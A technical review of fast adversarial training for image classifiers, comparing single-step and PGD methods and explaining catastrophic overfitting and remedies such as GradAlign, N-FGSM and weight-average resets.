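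Very little of this speedup comes from added compute, though not all of it comes from ideas. The cyclic schedule is an idea about optimization that reduces the number of operations. Choosing a smaller network is an engineering decision that also reduces them. Mixed precision leaves the number of operations about the same but runs them faster, on circuits that a chip-maker had to build first.

### Where the speed-up came from

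Wong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to 45% robust accuracy in six minutes, compared with about 80 hours for PGD-7. They timed the original PGD-7 and free-training programs on their own RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, so none of the difference comes from a newer processor. For the new runs, they searched for the smallest number of epochs that reached 45%.

| Training | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Minutes |
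|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7, original program | 205 | 1,456.22 | 4,965.71 |
| Free, m = 8, original program | 205 | 197.77 | 674.39 |
| PGD-7, new recipe | 10 | 104.94 | 17.49 |
| Free, m = 8, new recipe | 80 | 13.08 | 17.44 |
| Single step, new recipe | 15 | 25.36 | 6.34 |

Each time is the number of epochs multiplied by the seconds per epoch. For the single-step run, 15 × 25.36 is 380 seconds, or 6.34 minutes. (The figure of 205 epochs is rounded, so the first two products come out slightly high.)

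From the first row to the last, training became about 783 times faster. Most of that happened before anyone changed the attack:

$$\frac{4965.71}{17.49} \approx 284 \approx \underbrace{20.5}_{\text{fewer epochs}} \times \underbrace{13.9}_{\text{faster epochs}}$$

The factor of 20.5 comes mainly from the cyclic learning rate. The lower target also contributes, because the original program ran for its full published length instead of stopping at 45%.

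The factor of 13.9 combines the effects of mixed precision, a smaller network (an 18-layer ResNet) and different training code, and the published timings do not separate them. Wong and colleagues timed both precisions on ImageNet, where mixed precision made training 1.2 to 1.35 times faster. If the gain on CIFAR-10 was similar, the smaller network and new code together account for a factor of at least ten.

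Replacing the seven-step attack with a single step then gave

$$\frac{17.49}{6.34} \approx 2.8 \approx \underbrace{4.1}_{\text{faster epochs}} \times \underbrace{\tfrac{10}{15}}_{\text{more epochs}}$$

The first factor is close to the four predicted by the K + 1 rule, since PGD-7 needs eight passes per batch and the single-step method needs two. But training with the weaker single-step attack took 15 epochs to reach 45%, compared with 10 for PGD-7, which reduced the speedup by a third.

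One forward and backward pass over the whole training set took about 13 seconds with every method. PGD-7 and free training each made 80 of these passes, and the single-step method made 15 × 2 = 30. Free training gained the least from the new schedule and could use a learning rate of at most 0.04, compared with 0.2 for the other two methods.

The times leave out the search for the right number of epochs and learning rate, which took many more runs. They also vary from run to run. When Coleman and colleagues repeated DAWNBench entries, the standard deviation of the time to the target was as much as 12% of the mean. Free training and PGD-7 are therefore tied, but a factor of 2.8 is well outside that range.

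Wong and colleagues also wrote that their method needs no more compute than standard training. Its six-minute training time is close to the DAWNBench time from April 2018 on one V100. But by October 2019, at least three months before *Fast Is Better Than Free* appeared, the Stanford DAWN leaderboard had an entry at 58 seconds on the same processor.

### Reaching 45% is easier than reaching 50%

Wong and colleagues also claimed that single-step training with a random start is as effective as PGD training. Their own results contradict this once both methods use the new recipe and run for longer:

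| Training, new recipe | Epochs | Clean | Robust | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step, 10/255 | 30 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.17 |
| Free, m = 8 | 96 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.91 |
| PGD-7 | 40 | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.80 |

PGD-7 is 4.6 points more robust, but its clean accuracy is 1.4 points lower and it takes nearly six times as long to train. The claim that the two methods are equal relies on the 45.80% that Mądry and colleagues published for PGD-7 in 2017. That figure came from a different network, a weaker test attack and a much longer training run. The short PGD-7 run with a small network did much better, so the 2017 figure understates what PGD training can do.

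*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* confirms the gap on the same type of network, using averages over five runs. PGD-10 reached 50.48% and the random-start method 45.60%, with standard deviations of about 0.2. At 16/255, twice the usual budget, the gap was wider (30.65% against 22.24%), even with early stopping for the random-start method.

The 45% target doesn't show this difference because it is just below the best single-step result and well below the best PGD-7 result. Doubling the single-step run from 15 epochs to 30 added only about one percentage point, while extending PGD-7 training from 10 epochs to 40 added more than five. PGD-7 would have reached a 50% target in no more than 69 minutes, but none of the single-step runs that Wong and colleagues reported would have reached it.

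Stanford DAWN had warned about this problem in ordinary training. Methods tuned to reach a low threshold quickly can keep a network from reaching a higher one, so the organisers advised setting the threshold high.

The single-step method is still the better choice when time is very short. It reaches 46% in 12 minutes, while PGD-7 would complete only seven of the ten epochs it needs to reach 45% in that time. The single-step method therefore suits early experiments, where a researcher can try many ideas and retrain the best one with PGD afterwards. PGD-7 becomes more robust at some point between 17 and 69 minutes of training.

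### ImageNet in twelve hours

For ImageNet, Wong and colleagues added another DAWNBench technique, progressive resizing. The program trains on small images first and moves to larger ones later, since coarse shapes are enough to learn from at the start. They ran six epochs on small images, six on larger ones and three on the largest, on one machine with four RTX 2080 Ti cards. The comparison is with free training at m = 4, again with a 50-layer ResNet:

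| Training | Budget | Clean | Robust | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 2/255 | 60.90% | 43.43% | 12.14 |
| Free, m = 4 | 2/255 | 64.37% | 43.28% | 52.20 |
| Single step | 4/255 | 55.45% | 30.18% | 12.14 |
| Free, m = 4 | 4/255 | 60.42% | 31.08% | 52.20 |

Robust accuracy is about equal, but the single-step networks' clean accuracy is 3.5 points lower at the smaller budget and five points lower at the larger one. The training times are also not quite comparable, because free training ran at full precision. With mixed precision, free training took 38.76 hours, which reduces the single-step method's speed advantage from 4.3 times to 3.2 times.

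Nearly all of that remaining factor comes from making fewer passes. The single-step run made 15 × 2 = 30 and free training made 92, a ratio of 3.1. Progressive resizing saved very little time over the whole run because the last three epochs, on large images, took almost as long as the six before them. It may also make results less reliable. Coleman and colleagues ran each of four fast.ai entries that used it five times. One entry reached the accuracy target in only three of five runs, and another in four.

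Wong and colleagues also ran free training with the single-step method's schedule and amount of computation to see how much the attack itself contributed. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, free training reached 27.81% robust accuracy, 2.4 points less than the single-step method. They cautioned that they had not tuned the schedule for free training and that more epochs might have closed the gap.

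They did not train an ImageNet network with PGD. Shafahi and colleagues had trained one with PGD-2 at 4/255, which took 174 hours on four older processors. That network was almost nine points more accurate on clean images than the single-step network and about six points more robust, although its robustness was measured with a slightly different attack.

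## Why single-step training can suddenly lose all robustness

Wong and colleagues coined the term "catastrophic overfitting" for a failure they saw in their training runs. A network trained against a one-step attack becomes moderately robust over many epochs, then loses nearly all its robustness to PGD within an epoch or two. Training accuracy doesn't reveal the failure, because the network classifies more of the one-step examples correctly than before. Clean accuracy usually rises too.

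Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion recorded a typical collapse in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at the usual budget of 8/255. Around epoch 23 of 30, test accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% higher than under FGSM, so one step had been solving the inner maximization problem almost as well as many steps.

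A slightly longer attack can also miss the collapse. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) followed a similar run at short intervals. Accuracy under three small PGD steps rose to 86% while accuracy under ten-step PGD was collapsing.

Despite the name, this is unlike ordinary overfitting, because PGD accuracy falls to zero on the training images as well. (In robust overfitting, a slower problem, only test robustness falls.)

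### Do examples have to cover the whole budget?

Plain FGSM changes every colour value by exactly ε. With the random start that Tramèr and colleagues proposed in 2017, each value can change only by −ε, 0 or +ε. Wong and colleagues suspected that a network trained on such examples becomes robust only to changes of those sizes, and concluded that adversarial examples need to span the whole range of allowed changes.

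They supported this by running PGD against a collapsed network and a healthy one. Most of the changes PGD found against the healthy network were near the limit, while more of those it found against the collapsed network were smaller. A uniform random start adds these smaller changes to training, but a step of 2ε pushes every value back to the limit, which would explain why training with that step size fails.

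Free training seems to contradict this idea, since its perturbations also consist only of −ε, 0 and +ε, and its networks resist PGD. Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tested the idea directly. They ran PGD-10 during training as usual, but moved every entry of the finished perturbation to −ε or +ε before the network trained on it. Even without intermediate values, the network reached 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10.

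So training can succeed using only perturbations at the corners of the budget, where every entry is at its limit. But the corner must raise the loss enough, and a single step can fail to find one that does.

### Shorter perturbations and a straighter loss

FGSM relies on the loss being nearly linear within the budget, so that its gradient hardly changes there. For a smooth loss, the error of the linear approximation grows roughly with the perturbation's squared length (the sum of its squared entries). Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued that the random start helps only because it shortens the perturbation.

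The effect is easy to work out for one colour value. With a budget of 8 levels and a step of 10, 62.5% of random starts end at the full 8 levels, a squared change of 64. The others end evenly spread between 2 and 8 levels, where the mean squared change is 28. The overall mean is

$$0.625 \times 64 + 0.375 \times 28 = 50.5 \approx 0.79\,\epsilon^2.$$

For a general step α between 0 and 2ε, with a = α/ε, the same calculation gives

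$$\frac{E[\delta_i^2]}{\epsilon^2} = \frac{1}{3} + \frac{a^2}{2} - \frac{a^3}{6}.$$

The table applies this to the cases tried at 8/255 by Wong and colleagues and by Andriushchenko and Flammarion. The typical change is the square root of the mean squared change.

| Start | Step | Mean squared change | Typical change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | ε | 0.67ε² | 6.5 levels | Robust |
| Random | 1.25ε | 0.79ε² | 7.1 levels | Robust |
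| Random | 2ε | ε² | 8 levels | Collapse |
| Clean image | ε | ε² | 8 levels | Collapse |
| Clean image | 7/8 of ε | 0.77ε² | 7 levels | Robust (with early stopping) |

The last row is the most informative because it involves no randomness. Every entry is exactly −7 or +7 levels, so these examples are no more varied than those of plain FGSM. Training on them still worked almost as well as training with a random start, while the full step reached only 36.35% even with early stopping.

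A rough calculation suggests that the leftover perturbation from the previous batch, which also worked as a starting point, belongs in the same group. Suppose the perturbation begins at zero and is independent of the new images' gradients. An entry at ±ε then stays there half the time and otherwise returns to zero, while an entry at zero always moves to ±ε. In the long run a third of the entries are zero, which gives 0.67ε² again.

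But the PGD-10 training that used only corners had full-length perturbations and did not collapse, so length alone cannot be the cause. A long perturbation is a problem only when the attack computes it from a single gradient.

Shortening the perturbation also only moves the failure to larger budgets. On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training worked up to 6/255 and FGSM training with a random start worked up to 9/255, but the random-start version ended with 0% robust accuracy at 10/255. On SVHN, the random-start version already collapsed at 8/255.

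### Measuring the curvature

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how linear the loss is by comparing its gradient at an image x with its gradient at a random nearby point x + η. They averaged the cosine of the angle between the two gradients and called the result gradient alignment. It is 1 if the loss is linear within the budget and about 0 if the gradients are unrelated.

In their CIFAR-10 run, alignment began at about 0.85, was 0.95 just before the collapse, and fell to 0.05 in the same epoch that PGD accuracy fell. The high starting value explains why FGSM training works at first. They also proved that a very wide one-layer convolutional network with random weights has an alignment of at least 0.5, however large the budget, so a low value has to come from training.

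They then reproduced the collapse in a network small enough to inspect, with one convolutional layer of four 3 × 3 filters. It collapsed around epoch 6 of FGSM training at 10/255. One filter had become an edge detector that greatly amplifies fine noise, and only its weights kept growing. Small random changes to the image switched many of the network's units on or off, which changed the gradient completely. Setting this filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

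The small network shows that the collapse doesn't require depth or a huge number of weights. However, the researchers could not find particular filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks, so it may be less localized in large networks.

The ImageNet results do not fit the argument about perturbation length. At 6/255, training with a random start collapsed after about three epochs and ended with 0.1% robust accuracy, while plain FGSM, with its longer perturbations, reached 20.6%. Plain FGSM also did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, and was slightly more robust than the random start at both. ImageNet training took too much computation to repeat with other random seeds, so the result at 6/255 may be a fluke. Still, it is the opposite of what Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

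### GradAlign

If a curved loss causes the collapse, training could penalize the curvature directly. GradAlign, the remedy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed, adds this term to the loss:

$$\lambda\,\big(1 - \cos(\nabla_x L(x),\, \nabla_x L(x+\eta))\big),$$

where η is uniform within the budget and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The term depends only on the directions of the two gradients and not on their size.

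The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at 16/255, averaged over five runs without early stopping. The attack is 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

| Training | Clean | Robust | Standard deviation of robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 73.76% | 0.00% | 0.00 |
| Random start | 72.18% | 0.00% | 0.00 |
| Free, m = 8 | 48.10% | 0.00% | 0.00 |
| FGSM + GradAlign | 58.46% | 28.88% | 0.70 |
| PGD-2 | 68.65% | 9.92% | 14.00 |
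| PGD-2 + GradAlign | 61.38% | 29.80% | 0.42 |
| PGD-10 | 60.28% | 33.24% | 0.52 |

Early stopping raises the robust accuracy of random-start training from zero to 22.24%, compared with 30.65% for PGD-10 under the same stopping rule, but it often lowers clean accuracy substantially. GradAlign does better than early stopping and lets the run finish. The large spread in PGD-2's results means that some of its runs collapsed, so using two steps does not reliably prevent collapse at this budget.

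Penalizing the size of the gradient, or the size of its change, also prevented collapse at 8/255. At 16/255 both penalties did worse than GradAlign, with 13.64% for the penalty on the gradient's size, which varied widely between runs, and 25.38% for the penalty on its change. This suggests that the gradient's direction matters more than its size.

Training with GradAlign is about three times slower than plain FGSM training, because reducing its penalty requires differentiating through a gradient computation. By the K + 1 rule, that is as slow as PGD-5. At the standard budget of 8/255, GradAlign reached 47.58%, while PGD-2 reached 48.43% with half as many passes. GradAlign is good evidence about the cause of the collapse, but PGD-2 is the better choice for training at this budget.

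### Runs that collapse and recover

Bai Li and colleagues noticed in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* that researchers normally test robustness once per epoch, which is too rarely to see a short collapse. They trained networks with the random start and tested them every ten batches near the end of the run. PGD accuracy dropped suddenly in both the failed run and the successful one, but in the successful run it recovered within a few batches, while in the failed run it stayed down.

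They concluded that the random start works by letting the network recover its robustness. When the gradient at the clean image becomes misleading, a gradient from a random nearby point may still lead to a real error, and training on that error restores robustness. Recovery usually works but sometimes fails, so a long run eventually collapses and doesn't recover. Li and colleagues trained 25 networks with different random seeds for up to 100 epochs, with the learning rate set to drop at epochs 50 and 75. All 25 collapsed before epoch 70.

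To test this explanation, they removed the random start and used brief periods of PGD training to restore robustness instead. Every 20 batches, they measured PGD accuracy on held-out images. If it had dropped sharply, they trained with PGD-10 for the next 20 batches, then returned to plain FGSM. The network lost its robustness several times but recovered each time, and it was robust at the end of training.

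A network might regain robustness only against the PGD attack used for the repair, so they also tested a newly repaired network against other attacks. Its accuracy was between 38.7% and 41.1% under all four attacks they tried, including FAB from AutoAttack.

Adding the random start back made collapses, and therefore repairs, much rarer. The combined method is cheap, and it allows single-step training to run long enough to benefit from a slower learning-rate schedule:

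| Training (CIFAR-10, 18-layer ResNet) | Clean | Robust | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, 30 epochs | 83.41% | 46.14% | 12 |
| Random start with repairs | 83.54% | 48.43% | 28 |
| The same, followed by PGD-10 | 83.18% | 53.09% | 41 |
| PGD with early stopping | 83.43% | 51.74% | 166 |

For the third row, they trained with single steps at half the budget for 70 epochs and then with PGD at the full budget for fewer than ten. The resulting model was more robust than one trained with PGD throughout, and training took a quarter of the time because it used the slower PGD attack only near the end. Some of the gain in robustness comes from starting with a smaller budget, since PGD training with the same change in budget reached 52.14%.

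These results fit well with the idea of a curved loss. The single step fails when the loss becomes too curved, and training on a few batches of better attacks straightens it again. Li and colleagues add that the collapse is reversible at first, and that a network that has just lost its robustness is very different from one that never had any.

The two groups disagree about what the random start does. If it matters because it helps a network recover from collapses, a fixed step of 7 levels from the clean image should be less safe, since it has no randomness. But Andriushchenko and Flammarion found it about as good. Testing a network every ten batches while training it with this fixed step would show whether short steps prevent collapses or whether the network recovers from them without a random start.

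### A shortcut that resembles a backdoor

A curved loss explains why the attack fails, but not why a network would learn such a loss. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the network learns to use the attack's perturbation as a clue to the label.

They compare this to a backdoor attack, in which someone adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some training images and gives them all a chosen label. The network learns to associate the two, so it works normally on clean images but gives the chosen label whenever the trigger appears. Because FGSM uses the true label, its perturbations could contain a weak trigger for the correct class, much like the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues described.

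On this view, a collapsed network has two pathways, one for the image and one for the perturbation. Some of Zhao and colleagues' observations fit this well. They trained a network with the random start at 16/255, and after it collapsed, it classified the attacked training images at least as accurately as the clean ones. Its final test accuracy was 80.80% on clean images, 76.62% under FGSM and zero under PGD.

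Zhao and colleagues have weaker evidence for the trigger itself. If each class had a strong trigger, perturbations for different classes should look different. They did in the healthy network, but they overlapped completely in the collapsed one. The researchers infer that most of each perturbation carries no information about the class and that the trigger is only the small part that remains.

To look for that remainder, they kept a running average of the perturbations for each class and added a loss term that penalizes perturbations for resembling their class average. Training with the random start then finished with 21.00% accuracy under 50-step PGD instead of zero. This result is consistent with a trigger, but it is weak evidence for one because GradAlign also prevents collapse, and its penalty doesn't involve class averages.

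A more direct test would be to add the average perturbation for "cat" to pictures of ships. If that perturbation is a trigger, a collapsed network should start classifying the ships as cats, and a healthy one should do this much less often. A curved loss alone gives no reason to expect this difference.

The comparison with backdoors led to useful remedies. One is to train a collapsed network on clean images for an epoch and then resume adversarial training. This restored robustness, but collapse tended to return.

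Collapsed networks had a few weights much larger than the average for their layer. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty that grows exponentially with a weight's distance from that average and becomes severe when the distance is about ten times the average. With this penalty, all three of their random-start runs at 16/255 stayed stable, reaching 74.84% clean accuracy and 15.70% under AutoAttack. An ordinary penalty on large weights did not prevent collapse, and clipping large weights helped only partly.

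The oversized weights resemble the single growing filter in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's small network. However, Zhao and colleagues report that all three of their GradAlign runs at 16/255 collapsed, while Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse at that size or even at 32/255. The most likely reason is a difference in settings, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion also got collapses when they made λ too small. Either way, GradAlign seems less dependable than its original results suggest.

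### Weights that drift

In a single-author preprint, Pan looked for the cause in the weights and the path they follow during training. Pan trained none of the competing methods and took their scores from *FastAT Benchmark*, which Pan co-wrote.

Pan trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255 and saved two copies of the network every 100 batches. One held the current weights and the other a running average of them, in which each new set of weights counts for 0.05%. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 in all three runs. In the run Pan describes in most detail, this is what happened between two successive checkpoints:

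| | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the training attack and PGD | 0.82 | 0.00 |

Throughout this time, the averaged weights kept between 44% and 46% accuracy under PGD-10. (Before testing them, Pan had to recompute the stored statistics for batch normalization, without which the averaged network does no better than guessing.)

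More frequent checkpoints showed that the fall in robustness took only about 75 batches. But the cosine between the two attacks had begun to decline 200 to 300 batches earlier, so measuring it often enough can give warning of the collapse. The network also lost robustness on some images well before others, and it tended to start with those it had classified correctly by a small margin. The order was similar in a second training run.

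Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights w̄ to the current weights w:

$$w(t) = \bar{w} + t\,(w - \bar{w}), \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

Along such paths after the collapse, robustness to PGD-10 fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level and was no lower at the collapsed end than at the robust end. Pan concludes that training neither pushes the weights toward collapse nor brings them back. The loss is nearly flat in that direction, so random variation between batches can move the weights there.

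There are two reasons to doubt this. In the run that Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded, accuracy on FGSM examples doubled at the collapse, which suggests that the training loss fell considerably. Pan's training also used heavy label smoothing, which spreads 40% of the target probability evenly across the classes. This keeps the loss above roughly 1.5 however good the network is, while guessing gives a loss of 2.3. If the loss Pan measured includes this smoothing, a 7.5% change is about a sixth of the range between those values, which is too large to call flat.

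The stability of the averaged weights is also not very surprising, because about 95% of the average comes from weights more than 100 batches old, so a collapse lasting 75 batches could barely affect it. In the benchmark's published runs, the averaged weights collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four of 11 CIFAR-10 runs, and eventually in all nine CIFAR-100 runs that Pan could check. A delay alone doesn't easily explain why the average never collapsed in the other seven CIFAR-10 runs.

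### Resetting to the averaged weights

If the averaged weights are still robust after a collapse, a program can restore them. Pan measures PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 held-out images after each epoch, which the benchmark already does to choose the best checkpoint. When this accuracy falls more than 8 points below its best value so far, the program replaces the current weights with the average. It waits at least three epochs between resets and makes at most five.

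The threshold for how far accuracy can drop before a reset must be chosen carefully. Over 600 epochs of healthy training, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while the first bad epoch of every collapse was at least 9.6 points below. With a threshold of 8, one run recovered and reached 50.61% under AutoAttack. With a threshold of 10, the same run first reset an epoch later, after the average had already deteriorated, and finished at 7.94%.

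However, the reset fails for plain FGSM training, the method on which Pan measured the drift. There, the average gradually followed the weights into collapse, and the final AutoAttack score was 38.34%. Pan attributes this to a steady bias in the drift, but a steady bias means that something in training pushes the weights toward collapse, which is hard to reconcile with a loss that is unaffected by collapse.

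Pan therefore applied the reset to a different single-step method, which also penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. It takes 1.05 hours to train on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the best cheaper methods and about two hours for PGD. These are the AutoAttack scores at 8/255, with the rivals' scores taken from the benchmark:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
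|---|---|---|---|
| Pan's method with resets | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |
| LIET, a single-step method | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |

Resets contributed little to most of this success. None occurred in the reported runs on CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet (200 ImageNet classes at 64 × 64 pixels), or in three of the four runs on CIFAR-10. The scores from those runs are due to the underlying method, whose penalty strengths Pan tuned separately for each dataset.

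The fourth CIFAR-10 run is the best test of the remedy. It needed three resets according to Pan's text, or four according to the table of results, and it finished as robust as the others. Resetting the same run just once, at epoch 18, without checking its robustness, gave a score of 49.99%. Changing the loss instead of the weights gave only 7.05%, so the recovery seems to come from the averaged weights.

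Without resets, two of the four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed. One of these collapses would have gone undetected because the run's accuracy on attacked held-out images stayed at 59% to the end, even though its test accuracy under 50-step PGD was only 25.6%. The run with the same seed in the main experiment finished at 50.40% without any resets, so resets cannot explain why it didn't collapse. Pan notes that adding measurements to a run changes its random numbers and can change which seeds collapse. Pan also calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

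### Which explanations can be true together

The PGD experiment with corners contradicted the idea that examples must span the whole budget. The other explanations all involve a single-step attack that stops finding real errors, and they mostly describe different parts of that event. Each measurement of the gradients shows it happening. A network could learn a shortcut that makes the loss sharply curved, and whether it then recovers may depend on what the next few attacks find.

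Li and colleagues' repairs also fit Pan's measurements. Along the path into the collapse, robustness to PGD falls steeply even where the FGSM loss changes little, so training on PGD examples should pull the weights back. It did so even in plain FGSM training, where resetting to the average had failed.

The explanations differ mainly on whether the collapse lowers the training loss. If the network learns a shortcut, its loss on FGSM examples should fall as the shortcut forms, but if the weights merely drift, the loss should stay about the same. Repeating Pan's measurements without label smoothing would help settle this, especially if they covered several epochs after the collapse.

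A smaller disagreement concerns where in the network the damage lies. Zhao and colleagues suspect a few oversized weights. Pan took a collapsed network and restored the blocks of weights that had changed most, about a fifth of them, to their earlier values. Robust accuracy rose only from 4% to 13%, compared with 41% before the collapse, so the damage seems to be widespread. But restoring only the individual oversized weights, rather than the blocks that had changed most, would test the claim of Zhao and colleagues more fairly.

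## Later single-step methods compared under equal conditions

Since GradAlign, researchers have proposed many remedies for catastrophic overfitting that need less computation. Most change the attack's starting point, add a penalty to the loss, or do both. Their papers used different training settings, so the published scores don't show which remedy works best.

### More noise and no clipping

*Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) proposes the simplest remedy, N-FGSM. This method doubles the range of the random start to 2ε in either direction, takes an FGSM step of ε from there, and does not clip the result. The training images can therefore be up to 3ε away from the originals, which is three times the budget.

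Clipping would defeat the purpose of the larger noise. Suppose the budget is 8 levels and the noise changes a colour value by +16. The gradient step then brings the total change to +8 or +24, depending on the gradient's sign. Clipping would set both to +8, so the gradient would have no effect and the network would be training on noise.

These perturbations are long. If the noise and the gradient signs are independent, the mean squared change is

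$$\tfrac{4}{3}\epsilon^2 + \epsilon^2 \approx 2.33\,\epsilon^2,$$

which is a typical change of about 12 levels. Plain FGSM changes each value by only 8 levels and collapses. This is hard to square with the argument of Andriushchenko and Flammarion that a random start helps by shortening the perturbation. Length isn't what helps either, because robust accuracy still fell to zero when de Jorge and colleagues lengthened the FGSM step without adding noise. They think the noise itself smooths the loss. After N-FGSM training, the loss surface looked much like the one GradAlign produces.

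Larger steps need more noise. With noise of up to ε and no clipping, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.68% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but a step of 1.5ε gave 0%. The default noise level of 2ε worked in nearly all experiments with an 18-layer network. A wider network needed 4ε on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 16/255, so the method still needs some tuning.

On ImageNet at 6/255, de Jorge and colleagues measured 17.12% for N-FGSM, 16.49% for the random start and 0.08% for plain FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found the reverse at this budget. Single ImageNet runs near the point of collapse are evidently unreliable for judging which method is safer.

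### Starting from a stored perturbation

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked how often the training examples fooled the network. With plain FGSM and with the random start, this rate dropped sharply when robustness collapsed, but with PGD-2 it did not. PGD-2 is the same as FGSM from a starting point that is already adversarial, so they looked for a way to get such a starting point without computing an extra gradient.

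FGSM-PGI stores perturbations from earlier in training. One version starts each attack from the previous batch's perturbations, as in one of the experiments by Wong and colleagues. Another starts from the perturbation computed for the same image one epoch earlier. The third adds up the gradient signs from all earlier epochs, giving older ones less weight, and moves the starting point in the direction of the total.

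Suppose a colour value's gradient signs over four epochs are +, +, − and +, and each epoch's total is its sign (+1 or −1) plus 0.9 times the previous total. The totals are 1, 1.9, 0.71 and 1.64. They stay positive, so the starting point remains at +8 levels. The version that stores information from only the last epoch would go from +8 to 0 in the third epoch and back to +8 in the fourth.

FGSM-PGI also has a penalty. It adds to the loss the squared difference between the network's outputs at the starting point and after the step:

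$$\lambda\,\|f_\theta(x+\delta_{\text{step}}) - f_\theta(x+\delta_{\text{start}})\|^2.$$

With the penalty, the three versions reached 47.47%, 47.94% and 49.00% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. In *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW*, Jia, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained FGSM-PGI without its penalty and got 43.26%, only about a point more than the 42.20% they got from a random start. Most of the gain therefore comes from the penalty rather than the stored perturbations, but the penalty also raised training time from 51 minutes to 73.

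Storing perturbations also takes memory. At 32-bit precision, one perturbation for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes 0.6 GB. The third version stores both a starting point and a running total for each image, so it needs about 1.2 GB, close to the extra memory that Pan and Yao measured. On Tiny ImageNet, they measured a total of 18.57 GB, compared with 4.56 GB for N-FGSM. For full ImageNet at the usual 224 × 224 pixels, one set of perturbations would take nearly 800 GB.

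### Penalties on the change in output

NuAT, a method from 2021, adds a penalty for the difference between the outputs on clean and attacked images. For each batch, these differences form a matrix with one row per image and one column per class, and the penalty is proportional to the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values.

Suppose a batch has two images and four classes, and the attack changes the first image's outputs by (+1, −1, 0, 0). If it changes the second image's outputs in the same way, the singular values are 2 and 0, and the nuclear norm is 2. If it changes them by (0, 0, +1, −1) instead, the singular values are both 1.41 and the nuclear norm is 2.83. The sum of the squared changes is 4 in both cases. So the nuclear norm penalizes an attack more when it changes different images' outputs in different ways.

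NuAT also uses the penalty when it computes the attack, which seems largely unnecessary. When Jia, Chen and colleagues left the penalty out of the attack but kept it in the training loss, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 47.36% to 47.06% and training time fell from 102 minutes to 73.

You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, derived a penalty from the loss itself. Let Δ be the change in the network's class scores under attack, p its predicted probabilities on the clean image, and y a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores, and its curvature is never more than ½. It follows that

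$$L(f(x+\delta)) \;\le\; L(f(x)) + \Delta^{\top}(p-y) + \tfrac14\|\Delta\|^2.$$

Their method trains on the right-hand side instead of the left. For example, if two classes have scores of 2 and 0, the first is correct, and an attack changes both scores to 1, the true loss rises from 0.13 to 0.69. The bound is 0.13 + 0.24 + 0.50 = 0.87, so the training loss somewhat overstates the attack's effect. The gap widens as the change in scores grows.

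On CIFAR-10, training on the bound raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.17% to 47.00% for N-FGSM and from 48.33% to 49.91% for PGD-10. It lowered accuracy from 43.34% to 38.48% for the random start. You and Lee suggest that smoothing the loss around poor adversarial examples does more harm than good.

The gain for PGD looks reliable, since a second set of their results has almost the same figures. The gain for N-FGSM is less certain because its score without the bound, at the same budget, differs by 3.8 points between the two sets (it is 48.98% in the second). This difference is unexplained and is twice the gain.

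### Checking linearity without second derivatives

GradAlign is slow because it has to differentiate through a gradient. Other penalties measure the linearity of the loss differently. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) bases its penalty on the error of the linear approximation, which is the gap between the true loss at a perturbed image and the loss estimated there from the gradient.

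ELLE, which Rocamora, Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares only loss values. It picks two random points within the budget and a third on the line between them. If the loss were linear, its value at the third point would be the weighted average of its values at the other two. The penalty is the squared difference from that average. For example, if the losses at the ends are 1.0 and 1.4, a linear loss would be 1.2 at the midpoint. If the actual loss there is 1.9, the penalty is 0.7², or 0.49. Computing these losses takes extra forward passes, but an ordinary backward pass can then reduce the penalty.

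### Removing the label from the perturbation

LIET is based on the idea that a collapsed network uses the perturbation to identify the label. One way to test this is to add a "cat" perturbation to pictures of ships, and two groups have done something close to it.

*Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023) describes giving each image a random label and computing the FGSM perturbation for that label. This perturbation should make the network less likely to predict the label, but after a collapse the network mostly predicts it.

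Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination*, found that label information from certain images can transfer to others. This finding fits a learned shortcut better than Pan's later account of aimless drift, but it doesn't establish that the shortcut causes the collapse.

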